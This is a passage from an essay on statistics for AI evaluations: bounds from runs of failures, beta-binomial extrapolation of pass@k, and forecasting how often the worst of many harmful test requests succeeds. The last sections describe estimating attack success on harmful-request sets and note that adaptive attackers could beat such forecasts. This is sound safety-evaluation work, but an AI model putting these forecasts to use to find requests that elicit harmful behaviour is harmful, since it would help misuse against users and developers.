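The purpose of a measure doesn't explain why a model fails. In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps overall, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18. A model that failed at the first step in those seven attempts would have the same success rate, but someone trying to predict the effect of better tools or further training would treat the two models very differently. A supporter of the proposal can fairly answer that prediction is a purpose too, but the best measure for prediction then depends on facts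 about the model that don't change with the purpose.

We also can't work out from a measure's purpose how often a model would succeed in attempts that nobody has run. Someone who can easily retry needs to know this after 50 failures, when the expected number of attempts per success, 1/p, could still be 100 or infinite.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a model fails n times in a row, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one for which n failures have a 5% chance:

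(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

At this highest rate, another n attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. So 100 failures can't rule out that chance for the next 100 attempts, and 1,000 failures can't rule it out for the next 1,000.

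That is the extreme case, not a forecast. If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts after n failures is m/(n + m + 1), which is just under 50% when n and m are both 100. Someone who already suspected that the problem was beyond the model would estimate a lower chance.

On 56 problems in the Erdős benchmark, GPT-6 Astra made two to five attempts each and failed all 172. The failures on any one problem rule out very little, but the results for the whole set are more informative. Excluding the two problems it always solved, the model tried 59 problems at least twice and solved three of them at least once. If it had a 10% chance per attempt on every problem, it should have solved about 16. Most of the success rates are therefore probably below 10%, although some could be well above it.

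One model's failures are even weaker evidence of what other models can't do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. People or AI systems could therefore solve at least some of the problems that GPT-6 Astra had repeatedly failed two months earlier.

The same reasoning applies to the ten unsolved problems from the original FrontierMath that GPT-5 failed to solve in another 100 attempts each. Epoch AI took this to rule out a "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 could solve with 100 more chances. But ten problems is a small sample. At 95% confidence, another 100 attempts at every unsolved problem could still solve up to 26% of them, which would raise the share of problems solved from 46% to about 60%.

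### Predicting the results of more attempts

The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives pass@k only when k is no larger than the number of samples per problem, so anyone who wants pass@10,000 from 50 samples has to extrapolate. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that success probabilities across a benchmark follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. This is the beta-binomial model, and its prediction is

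pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 1 and β = 9, this simplifies to k/(k + 9), which is 10% for one sample, 53% for 10 and 92% for 100.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on MATH, CodeContests and a set of harmful requests, on which models had made 10,000 attempts at each item. The method used at most 10,000 attempts in total from each set, up to about 100 per item, to predict pass@k for k up to 10,000. Its predictions were closest to the true values, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. An older method, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic graph, often predicted pass rates above 100%. An earlier fit by Schaeffer and colleagues was consistently too low at large k.

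The new method also samples differently, always drawing next from the problems with the fewest successes so far. Kazdan and colleagues say that the benefit of this sampling is hard to separate from the benefit of the beta-binomial model on their real data.

The prediction can be badly wrong if success probabilities don't follow a beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a model that has a 30% chance of solving each problem in half of the benchmark and no chance of solving the rest. Its pass@k can't exceed 50%. With two samples per problem and a very large benchmark, 74.5% of the problems would have no success, 21% would have one and 4.5% would have two. A beta distribution with α = 0.7 and β = 3.97 gives the same percentages, but it predicts a pass@100 of 90%.

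Adding more problems wouldn't correct this error. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem determine only the benchmark averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. When k is larger than n, pass@k also depends on the averages of higher powers, up to p^k, so many different values of pass@k can fit the same data. Fitting a beta distribution means assuming values for the missing averages. More samples per problem would help, because a model almost never fails 30 times in a row on a problem with p = 30%. But it would take about 3 billion failures in a row to tell an impossible problem from one with p of one in a billion.

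Developers face a similar problem with rare harmful behavior, since a model that passes 1,000 test requests may receive billions from users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request produces the harmful behavior, then forecast how high this probability will be for the worst request in a much larger set. They fit a line through the ten highest estimated probabilities, on a scale where theory predicts that the extremes will lie roughly on a straight line.

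Suppose the worst of 100 requests typically works once in 10,000 (10^4) tries, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000 (10^3). The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 requests and 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then work about 2% of the time.

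When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. This kind of error matters most for safety because it makes a model look safer than it is. The largest test sets were also only 1,000 times the size of the sample, far short of billions of requests.

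All of these predictions assume that future attempts will resemble the ones already made. Pass@k requires attempts to be independent, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also assumes that they are. Attempts are not independent when an agent keeps notes from its failures or when a network's defenders fix a weakness after the first attack. Jones and colleagues let the requests differ but assume that users will send the same mix of requests as the testers did. They point out that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model, which could make a forecast from the test requests much too low.
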